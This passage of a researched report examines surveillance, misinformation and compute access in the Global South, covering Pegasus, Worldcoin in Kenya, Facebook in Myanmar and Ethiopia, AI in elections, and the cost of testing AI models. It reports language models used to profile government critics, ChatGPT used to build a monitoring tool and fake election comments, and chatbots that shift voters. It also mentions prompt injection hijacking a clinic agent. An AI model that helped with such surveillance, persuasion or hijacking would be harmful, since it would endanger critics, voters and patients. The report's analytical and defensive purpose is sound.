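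Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, developed a way to look for Pegasus infections remotely. *Hide and Seek* (2018) scanned the internet for servers that behaved like those Pegasus uses and grouped them by apparent operator, identifying 36. It then searched records that internet providers keep temporarily for traces of phones contacting those servers, and found suspected infections in 45 countries, including Kenya, Rwanda, Togo, Uganda and Zambia. NSO, which makes Pegasus, disputed the list. The method locates phones rather than NSO's customers, so another government may have targeted an infected phone in Kenya. A traveller's phone can also appear in the wrong country.

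Forensic examination of individual phones provides much stronger evidence. In 2022 Citizen Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now confirmed Pegasus infections among 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador, many of them from the investigative news site El Faro. Circumstantial evidence pointed to the government, which denied being a Pegasus customer. Police who can seize a phone don't need such advanced spyware. In 2025 Citizen Lab found FlexiSPY, a tracking app that anyone can buy, on phones that Kenyan police had taken from film-makers and later returned.

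People whose phones were infected have found it difficult to get a remedy, even abroad. WhatsApp sued NSO in California over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and a jury awarded it about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Any damages go to WhatsApp's owner, Meta, rather than to the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked. El Faro's journalists sued in the same state. A judge dismissed their case in 2024, ruling that it belonged elsewhere, but an appeals court revived it in July 2025.

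### Worldcoin in Kenya

Kenya shows what a court can do once a law is in place. Worldcoin is a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its staff scan people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb, which turns each pattern into a code that proves an account belongs to a distinct person. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the project, argues that the internet will need such proof as AI programs become hard to tell from people. In Kenya, Worldcoin offered people tokens worth about $50 for signing up, and in July 2023 thousands queued in Nairobi to have their eyes scanned.

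Kenya's data protection commissioner had told the company in May to stop collecting this data, but the scanning continued. By the time the interior ministry suspended the project on 2 August, more than 350,000 Kenyans had taken part. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-law group, took the matter to the High Court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the company had violated the Data Protection Act of 2019. She found that it had not adequately assessed the risks, as the Act requires before high-risk processing, and that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was not valid. She gave the company seven days to delete the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision and barred it from collecting more without a proper impact assessment and valid consent.

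The judgment disadvantages people who would gladly exchange an iris scan for $50, which is a lot of money in much of Kenya. But an iris can't be replaced like a stolen password, and few people in the queue could have judged what they were giving up. The judgment also came 21 months after the suspension, and nobody had to delete anything in that time.

Kenyans can challenge a foreign start-up more easily than the police. The Data Protection Act exempts processing needed for national security, so it protects them less against their own government's $219 million of surveillance technology. The High Court has still restrained the state in at least one case. In October 2021 it ruled against the rollout of the Huduma card, a national biometric identity card, because the government, like the start-up, had skipped a data protection impact assessment.

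### Whose choice it was

DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) rightly criticizes most writing on the subject for concentrating on China's ambitions and ignoring local demand. Malawi turned down the safe-city package that Chinese companies offered, so a poor country can refuse. A Thai interior ministry official told Feldstein that China hadn't offered his country any AI and that "Thais have to ask". Beraja and colleagues found a link between purchases and unrest, which also suggests that governments knew what they wanted.

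Some of the governments' aims were legitimate. Saudi Arabia has used cameras and wristbands to keep crowds of pilgrims safe in Mecca, and a tourist or shopkeeper in Nairobi might welcome a camera on the corner. Huawei credits its 1,800 high-definition cameras in Nairobi with more efficient policing, though a vendor's own account is weak evidence. The 2026 study found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 countries. Few independent evaluations exist, so cameras may still help, but governments have spent at least $2 billion without showing that the promised benefit is real.

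Rich countries use the same technology. In 2019 Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Marseille planned a network of intelligent cameras with help from ZTE, and police in Baltimore used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters. Owning the equipment is therefore weak evidence of abuse. Feldstein thought that the quality of government mattered most, perhaps because it affects whether people can challenge surveillance in court. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its facial recognition cameras, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled their use unlawful, a result that an opposition supporter in Harare would be unlikely to get. The police later resumed using the cameras under revised rules.

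The main responsibility for misuse thus lies with the governments that buy and operate the systems. Iluobe and Selvan found that the main risks discussed in African AI strategies are disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Of these, only data privacy comes close to covering what a state might do to its own critics. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that deepfakes attract attention partly because politicians are among the victims. Governments have less reason to draw attention to the dangers of surveillance that they control.

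Suppliers and their governments share some of the blame, because tied loans help buyers afford surveillance systems that their treasuries might otherwise have refused to fund, and governments that grant export licences choose to allow the sales. But using a local supplier or giving African countries more seats in international AI talks would not protect a protester in Kampala if the police kept the same powers.

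### What AI changes

Surveillance used to require many people. If one officer can watch ten screens, watching Nairobi's 1,800 cameras takes 180 officers at a time, or 540 over three eight-hour shifts. Software can search all the footage for a particular face or number plate, so the command centre needs staff only to act on the matches. *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) linked the spread of such systems to the falling price of their components. Feldstein had noted earlier that automation also removes a political check, because a ruler who needs fewer officers depends less on their loyalty.

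Speech and text were harder to monitor automatically. As Roberts and colleagues explain, agencies could already search calls and messages for keywords. But a search for "march" also returns every message about the month, and misses people who agree to "meet at the usual place". A large language model can take account of context, translate slang, summarise a long conversation and rank thousands of people by how hostile they seem to the government. It will make mistakes, especially in languages it handles poorly, and an officer may not notice that it has turned a joke in Luganda into a threat in the English summary. Better performance in these languages doesn't remove the danger, because a model good enough to advise a nurse in Hausa can also be used to monitor Hausa speakers.

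Governments are already trying to use AI for surveillance. In March 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. It was unclear whether the unit had begun using the model. Palestinians did not elect the government that records them and have little chance of stopping it in court. The same month, Axios reported that the United States planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of foreign students, many of whom come from the Global South, for signs of support for Hamas.

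In February 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to help write and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese authorities, which OpenAI could not verify. The tool appeared to run at least partly on Meta's open-weight Llama, so OpenAI could not shut it down by banning the accounts.

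A cloud provider can exert some control over its customers by withdrawing services. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after three news outlets reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers. By then, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere, according to The Guardian.

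## Who bore the costs of online misinformation

The people whom social media users attacked, often members of a minority, suffered most from online misinformation. A false accusation can harm someone who has never joined the network where it appears. The workers paid to read the attacks were also harmed, but less. Most users gained from a free service, and no government in the Global South had to borrow money to bring Facebook into the country, as many did for street cameras.

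### How moderation falls behind

A social network can add a million users at almost no cost, but moderating their posts requires staff who can read the language and know which words are insults there, and software trained on many examples labelled by people with the same knowledge. Because growth brings in advertising money and moderation doesn't, a company may operate in a country for years before it can moderate its service there.

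Facebook's ranking software chooses which posts people see, largely by predicting what they will react to. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that in 2017 the software began counting an angry face as five likes. Suppose a rumour that a Muslim shopkeeper has poisoned his sweets draws 100 angry faces, and a police denial draws 200 likes. The rumour scores 500 and the denial 200, so more people see the rumour, and some of them react angrily too. Facebook cut the weight of an angry face to four likes in 2018, and to zero in 2020 after its researchers had linked such reactions to misinformation.

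It is less clear how much harm ranking adds. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave thousands of American users a chronological feed during the 2020 election. These users saw more material from untrustworthy sources than users with the ranked feed, and their political attitudes barely changed. But the result may not hold in a country where hardly anyone removes the worst posts.

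If a poor country has little influence over Facebook, a persecuted minority within that country has even less. Leaving the platform wouldn't help the minority's members, since others could still write about them there.

### Facebook and the army in Myanmar

About 1 per cent of people in Myanmar used the internet in 2012. In 2013 the government opened the phone market to competition, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users there, about a third of the population, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Many of them used no other site.

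Researchers and activists had warned Facebook since 2013 that people were using it to stir up hatred of Muslims in Myanmar, particularly the Rohingya, a mostly stateless minority in the west of the country. Reuters found that in 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar and about four reviewers who spoke Burmese, or one for every 1.8 million users. By June 2018 it had about 60, or one for every 300,000. The form for reporting a post was at first in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak.

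Software was little help in detecting hate speech, partly because most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese letters that differs from the international standard, Unicode. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook itself found only 13 per cent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, and users reported the rest. Warofka (2018) reported for the company, in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, that this share had risen to 63 per cent by the third quarter of 2018. The improvement is real, but the percentage excludes posts that neither the software nor any user caught.

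Myanmar's army carried out the violence against the Rohingya. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts, killing 12 people. Soldiers responded by shooting villagers, raping women and burning homes across northern Rakhine State. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), which drew on 875 interviews, counted at least 392 villages partly or wholly destroyed and nearly 725,000 people driven into Bangladesh. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. The army had begun moving troops into the area weeks before the attacks, which suggests that it had planned the operation. The mission called for the army's senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, and found that the civilian government had spread false narratives and blocked inquiries.

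The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for those spreading hate, and called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it had improved in the months before the report. The mission didn't say how much of the violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent examination of that question. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March 2018, when he said social media had played a "determining role", according to Time, but the written report six months later is the better guide to what the mission could establish.

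Earlier events are also evidence against treating Facebook as the main cause. Violence in Rakhine in 2012 displaced more than 140,000 people, mostly Rohingya, when almost nobody in the country was online. A political party, monks and officials had prepared it with printed publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Facebook may still have made the hatred of 2017 easier to spread and harder to escape. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with hostile posts in places with more Facebook users, and that the link weakened during internet outages. No comparable study of Myanmar seems to exist.

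There is stronger evidence that the army itself used the platform. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examined 43 pages from July to December 2017 and found that they formed a single network with clear ties to the military. The pages shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes posted the same material within minutes of one another. Thirty-seven of the pages had no outward connection to the army, and 30 of those carried hate speech, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). A reader would have taken the posts for the opinions of many separate people. Facebook removed the pages in August 2018, a year after the worst of the killing.

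Facebook admitted that month that it had been "too slow", according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. It had already commissioned *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, which interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. The assessment concluded that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. The assessment also stressed that a minority of users were abusing the service, and that Facebook could not fix the country's laws and prejudices alone. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary published on an international law blog, called the report anodyne and disputed that it was a confession, as the press had read it.

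The admission brought the Rohingya no compensation. Amnesty International reported in 2022 that refugee groups in Bangladesh had asked Facebook for $1 million to fund education in the camps, and that the company had declined because it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

### An Ethiopian killing before a Kenyan court

Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia's Amhara region. In autumn 2021, during the war between the federal government and Tigrayan forces, Facebook posts showed his photograph, said where he lived and worked, and accused him of theft and of supporting the rebels. On 3 November armed men followed him home and shot him. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts and that Facebook told him eight days after the murder that it would remove one of them.

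Abrham sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, a researcher whom Facebook users had also threatened, and the Katiba Institute, which later won the Worldcoin judgment. They chose Kenya because a contractor's staff in Nairobi moderated posts from Ethiopia. They want Meta to stop its software from promoting incitement, employ more moderators for the region, and set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. Meta says that its rules forbid incitement and that it has invested heavily in moderating Ethiopian languages.

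Meta also argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over an American company not registered in Kenya. The High Court rejected this in April 2025 and allowed the case to continue. The ruling decided only that the claimants could sue in Kenya, and there appears to be no judgment yet on Meta's liability. To win, the claimants will probably have to show that the posts contributed to the killing. That link is easier to prove for one named man whose address was published than for 725,000 refugees.

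The gunmen are primarily responsible for Meareg's death. The Ethiopian state made matters worse for Tigrayans in general by cutting off phone and internet connections in Tigray for much of the war, so most people there couldn't see or reply to what others wrote about them.

### The 87 per cent figure

Facebook allotted the United States 87 per cent of its global budget for time spent classifying misinformation, and the rest of the world 13 per cent, according to The New York Times's report on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. Critics often describe the 87 per cent as a share of Facebook's misinformation budget, but it covers only working hours on one task and leaves out much other safety work. The Wall Street Journal, using the same disclosures, reported that the hours for 2020 totalled more than 3.2 million, and that 13 per cent of them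 went to content from outside the United States.

The New York Times set these shares against North America's 10 per cent of daily users. If that user share holds for the United States, the ratio per user is:

- United States: 87 ÷ 10 = 8.7
- everywhere else: 13 ÷ 90 = 0.144
- 8.7 ÷ 0.144 = about 60

Facebook's accounts for the end of 2020 support the user share, showing 195 million daily users in the United States and Canada out of 1.84 billion worldwide. Excluding Canadians would raise the ratio slightly, to about 68 if Americans were 9 per cent of users. The company spent about 51 seconds that year on each user in those two countries and 0.9 seconds on each user elsewhere.

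Facebook objected that the figures were incomplete because they omitted its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. The objection is fair, but to bring the ratio down even to 10 to 1, the fact-checkers' work outside the United States would have had to be five times what the documents record there. The year may also have been unusual because of the US presidential election.

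"Everywhere else" includes Germany and Japan, so the ratio doesn't measure a gap between North and South. Other documents from Haugen show that Facebook put India and Brazil in its highest-priority group for protecting elections, along with the United States. Small countries with little-known languages probably fared worse than the average, though the published figures don't show by how much.

Revenue does not fully explain the imbalance either. Judging by revenue figures for late 2023, an American or Canadian user earned the company about 12 times as much as one in Asia and the Pacific. That ratio is far below 60 to 1, even allowing for the different years and regions. American politicians and newspapers could also damage Facebook in ways that those in Addis Ababa could not.

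### The moderators in Nairobi

Hiring more people to read posts, the obvious remedy, transfers part of the harm to them. From 2019 Facebook's contractor Sama employed people in Nairobi to review posts in several African languages. They watched killings, rapes and child abuse for hours a day. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama said it paid well by local standards, which may be true. Many of the workers had few other job options.

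Daniel Motaung, a South African who lost his job at Sama after trying to organise a union, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. About 184 other moderators brought a second case in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating content for Meta and dismissed them. They allege that the dismissals were unlawful and that the next contractor refused to hire them. Meta argued in both cases that it wasn't their employer and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed.

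A psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital examined 144 of the moderators for the second case and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them. It was severe in 81 per cent. These moderators had chosen to sue, and there was no comparison group, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate among moderators in general. Some had also fled wars before they took the job. Still, a diagnosis in every person examined is hard to explain by selection alone.

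American moderators obtained compensation more easily through the courts. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a claim by more than 10,000 of them, who each received at least $1,000. After the Kenyan cases began, Meta's contractors moved much of the African work to Ghana, where lawyers were preparing similar claims in 2025. Workers whose courts protect them may therefore lose their jobs unless neighbouring countries set similar standards.

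### AI-generated content in elections

The United Nations panel on AI finds that generative AI makes misleading content easier to produce and to aim at particular people, and that this gradually weakens the shared facts on which public debate depends. There is little evidence on whether such content has changed votes in the South.

Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio and social media bots inflamed ethnic tension in Kenya's 2022 election. They cite a BBC article on false claims about candidates' academic qualifications, which is weak support. They also write that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings) worsened the war in Tigray. That war ended in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared and before convincing fakes became easy to make, and ordinary posts were enough to endanger Meareg Amare Abrha.

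The Ghanaian case is better documented. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the 2024 presidential election. The group placed the comments under its own posts to make it look as though it had an audience. Segun and colleagues describe this as an attempt to influence the result, but do not estimate how many voters saw the comments.

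The best measurements of AI-generated misinformation come from India. For *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024), Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard collected WhatsApp messages from several hundred volunteers in Uttar Pradesh in late 2023. Of 1,858 messages that had gone viral, about 1 per cent contained AI-generated material. During the 2024 general election, the fact-checking site BOOM published 258 checks of election claims, 12 of which involved AI. The volunteers may not be typical, and fact-checkers choose what to check, but the two methods are very different and both indicate that AI content was a small part of the problem.

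Crude editing could also mislead voters. In April 2024 a video spliced together from parts of a real speech seemed to show India's home minister, Amit Shah, promising to end job quotas for disadvantaged castes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and judged that half had no deceptive intent (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, 2024). In Pakistan, the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan approved speeches in a cloned version of his voice, while others faked a recording of him calling for a boycott of the vote. Candidates aligned with his party still won more seats than any other group, although nobody knows how they would have done without the cloned speeches or the fake recording.

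Video tools have improved since these counts. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi research group, found 70 AI-generated campaign videos from a ten-day period in June 2025, with about 23 million views in total. Many showed invented citizens endorsing a party. The view count doesn't show how many people watched or how they voted, but a party can now cheaply fill people's feeds with supporters who don't exist.

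Chatbots that argue with voters may matter more than fake videos. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which conversations with a chatbot moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 percentage points. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few voters would do unprompted. No election study in the Global South appears to have measured this effect outside an experiment.

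The existence of deepfakes also helps politicians deny real recordings. In 2023, Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two embarrassing audio clips as AI forgeries. The news site Rest of World consulted experts, who disagreed about the first clip but judged the second authentic.

The people who make these images are sometimes in danger too. In December 2024 unidentified men abducted several young Kenyans who had mocked President William Ruto online. One of them, Billy Mwangi, had shared an AI-generated picture of the president in a coffin. Mwangi returned home two weeks later. Human rights groups blamed the security services, which denied involvement.

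### Fact-checking and moderation since 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and limit its automated moderation to illegal and severe violations. He wanted fewer posts removed by mistake. Meta kept paying fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. Late that year, it asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out if it expanded the system that replaced fact-checking in the United States.

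The replacement, Community Notes, lets users write corrections and shows a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This may work well in a country with two large, hostile parties. But in Myanmar, supporters and opponents of the army could both believe a false claim about the Rohingya, and volunteers who write about politics in Burmese risk arrest.

Professional fact-checks seem to work in the Global South. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Reading a correction made people's beliefs more accurate in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, the researchers gave participants the corrections to read, whereas a correction on Facebook reaches only some of the people who saw the original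 claim.

Facebook also removes far less content than it did. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and those for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Some of the drop surely reflects fewer mistaken removals. Meta reported in 2025 that moderation errors in the United States had halved while harmful content had changed little overall. It does not publish these figures by country, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same is true in Myanmar.

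Human Rights Myanmar tested Facebook's moderation between August 2025 and July 2026. It found 232 posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international human rights law, more than half of them aimed at the Rohingya. Within a month, Facebook or the people who posted them had removed 132. The group then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook accepted three of those reports and removed 13 more posts after appeals, leaving 84 of the original 232, or 36 per cent, online.

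The researchers searched for such posts deliberately, so the sample can't show how common they are. Without a similar test from before 2025, it also can't show that the new policy made things worse. Oddly, Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Batch processing might explain this, but Human Rights Myanmar suspects that many reports reached a deadline and closed without any person or software assessing them.

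## Access to computing power

Human Rights Myanmar could test Facebook's moderation with ordinary accounts, but testing an AI model also takes computing power. The amount varies greatly with the kind of test, though nearly all safety work needs far less than building a leading model does.

### What safety work uses compute for

The simplest tests consist of asking a model questions and scoring the answers. A researcher with a laptop can do this over an API, and the fee paid to the provider covers the computing power.

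She then has to repeat the questions, because most models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose one time in 100. If she collects 20 answers, about as many as the Hausa study collected per model, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) that none contains the mistake, so the model would usually pass. With 300 answers, that chance falls to 5 per cent. She has to run the whole test again whenever the provider updates the model.

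Adapting an open-weight model requires direct access to a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip that does most AI work. A developer who tunes a model to read clinic notes in Hausa, for example, usually trains only a small set of added parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this may take a few hours on one GPU.

Some safety research examines a model's internal activity. The United Nations panel describes a small program, trained on this activity, that predicts whether the model is being honest. To build one, researchers need the model's parameters, which take up a lot of memory in the largest models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters at about one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes that eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold, so in practice it needs two machines with eight chips each. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, advertises a price of $2.65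 per chip per hour in *GPU Cloud Providers in Africa 2026* (2026). At that price, the two machines would cost $42 an hour, or about $85,000 for 250 eight-hour days. The billion-dollar training run in the forecast that Okolo and Raji cite would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

### What a test costs

The compute bill for a test is roughly:

languages × prompts × repeats × tokens per answer × price per token

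The figures below are illustrative. They assume a price of $10 per million tokens and a local research salary of $1,000 a month.

| Kind of test | Languages | Prompts | Repeats | Tokens per answer | Cost | Months of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | $500 | 0.5 |
| Long reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 | $5,000 | 5 |
| Agent tasks | 10 | 100 | 5 | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | 50 |

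The agent test would cost about six months' salary for a researcher at a London institute paying $8,000 a month, but more than four years' salary at the local rate. Testing also costs more in languages that need more tokens to express the same sentence.

The price per token matters as much. The lowest price in Stanford's AI Index for a model as good as the first ChatGPT's is 7 cents per million tokens, and at that price the short-answer test would cost $3.50. The agent figure may be too high, because an agent uses many of its tokens to reread earlier material, and providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

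The formula leaves out the people who score the answers. The first test produces 50,000 answers. At a minute each, scoring them takes 833 hours, or about five months of one person's time, and costs ten times as much as the compute. A second AI model could do the scoring, but it may also be weak in Hausa. So for simple tests, a laboratory in a poor country will probably run out of money for staff before it runs out of money for compute.

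Agents cost more to test than chatbots. To find out whether a hidden instruction in a referral letter can hijack a clinic's agent, a laboratory has to build a realistic imitation of the clinic's records system and run the agent through whole tasks many times. The United Nations panel notes that such environments cost more to build than a set of test questions and that few organisations have invested enough in them. As clinics and ministries move from chatbots to agents, more of the testing they need will be this expensive.

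### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the United Nations panel. China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, had the remaining 10 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese shares for March 2025, so both sources are probably using the same estimate. Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio put Brazil's share of the world's computing power at 0.2 per cent, according to Digital Watch's record of a conference session, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Brazil has about 2.6 per cent of the world's people.

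Researchers who rent compute depend more on what cloud companies offer. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They counted 187 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres that a customer can choose to use) in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 regions. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, together nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world.

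Lehdonvirta and colleagues then grouped countries by their best chips. The "Compute North" consists of 17 countries with A100 or H100 chips, which are suited to training models. Setting aside the United States and China, India is the only one outside the Global North. The 13 countries in the "Compute South" have only the older V100, which is good enough to run many models but slow for training large ones. The study places all of them except Switzerland in the Global South, using the term loosely enough to include Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The remaining countries form a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs from these companies.

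The census counts regions, so a site with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with thousands. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that American sites had the most chips of any given type, so the real gap is probably wider than the census shows. But the census also leaves out smaller local cloud companies, which may matter in their home markets.

A later census by Oxford researchers covered nine companies and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The first census had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru. These three countries may be missing from the later census only because the researchers changed which chips they counted.

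Lehdonvirta and colleagues care about where data centres are because location affects what a government can legally require. A government with a data centre on its territory can demand an audit before a developer trains a model there, but a government without one cannot. Developers elsewhere can send their training jobs to American data centres with little loss of performance, which is one reason the chips stay concentrated. Location matters less to a researcher in Nairobi who only wants to run a test, because she can send it to those data centres too if she can pay for it.

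### What African researchers can afford

The claim that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI talent has adequate compute comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post for the United Nations Development Programme. Celina Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists, and Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which works to put GPUs in African countries. They analysed records of compute use by 11,000 Zindi members, though people often call their study a survey. One per cent had GPUs in their offices. Another 4 per cent paid for GPUs in the cloud, and most of those could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits each person's use.

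Zindi's members include students and hobbyists, so the 95 per cent figure is probably too high for professional researchers. It is a rough guide to how many would struggle to adapt a large model or study its internals. It does not measure who can test a model, because anyone with a laptop and some money can send questions through an API.

According to Tsado and Lee, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an old A100, or about $17 an hour. They also say $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, which is $33 an hour. Both prices look far too high for one chip. A single A100 cost roughly $4 an hour or less at the time, and in 2026 Spheron was renting out the faster H100 for $2.65 an hour. The most likely explanation is that the prices are for a machine with eight A100s. Amazon, the largest cloud company, rented A100s only in groups of eight, at about $33 an hour for all eight, and a long-term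 discount could explain the lower price. At Spheron's price, $1,000 a month rents one H100 for 377 hours, or more than 12 hours a day.

A popular figure understates the price of a GPU relative to African incomes. A Brookings essay on African AI safety research puts the cost of an A100 at 22 per cent of GDP per person in South Africa, 69 per cent in Senegal and 75 per cent in Kenya. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, gives the same percentages for Senegal and Kenya but refers only to "a GPU". Kenya's GDP per person is about $2,000, so 75 per cent is $1,500, enough for a good gaming graphics card. An A100 cost $10,000 or more, at least five times Kenya's GDP per person. GSMA puts the price of Nvidia's most powerful chips at up to $40,000, or about 20 times Kenya's GDP per person.

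### American export controls

Buyers of the best chips may also need the US government's permission, because American companies design nearly all of them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, none of them African, could buy chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced GPUs each over the following years. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

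The framework also required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Brookings essay raised the concern that African governments would struggle to qualify, partly because they lacked safeguards against misuse and because Chinese firms had built much of their digital infrastructure.

A testing laboratory with a few dozen GPUs would have been far below these limits, which mattered mainly to countries that hoped to host very large data centres.

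The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to comply. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) still counts the tiers among the barriers to AI in Africa, although it appeared ten months after the rule was rescinded. Earlier rules, from 2022 and 2023, remain in force. They require exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced chips to China and about 40 other countries, including Egypt, Libya, Sudan and Zimbabwe but not Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. No worldwide replacement for the framework seems to have taken effect. In January 2026 Washington eased its licensing policy for sales to China of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200.

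These rules concern the shipment of chips. In general they don't stop a researcher in Cairo from renting the same chip in London.

### Building, sharing or renting

Renting makes most sense for a laboratory that needs chips only occasionally. A $40,000 chip costs as much as 15,000 hours of rental at $2.65 an hour. A laboratory that needed a chip for two hours a day would take more than 20 years to use those hours. But Nageswaran and Poojari's *Let's welcome data centres* cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that AI hardware has an economic life of only about six years. To match the cost of renting, an owner would have to use the chip seven hours a day for all six years, and would still have to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs.

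Paying for cloud computing can be harder than finding available chips. Cloud companies generally ask for an international bank card, but Manouan and colleagues report that only 4.2 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Mobile money is far more common there, but the large cloud companies barely support it. They also charge in dollars, so bills rise when the local currency falls. The naira fell from about 460 to the dollar in mid-2023 to about 1,500 in early 2024, which more than tripled a Nigerian laboratory's bill in naira even if the dollar price stayed the same.

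Distance is a smaller problem. A signal takes 74 to 84 milliseconds to travel from Africa to a typical Amazon or Microsoft data centre and back, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The delay can disrupt a voice assistant but makes no difference to a test that runs overnight. According to Spheron, which has an interest in making this claim, the privacy laws of South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya mostly govern transfers of personal data, not the location of GPUs. A laboratory could therefore send invented medical questions to GPUs in London without difficulty, but would need legal advice before sending patients' records.

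Donors often pay for cloud credits, but Tsado and Lee found that leading researchers use up their credits within a few months. A laboratory may also become less independent if it accepts credits from a company whose models it tests.

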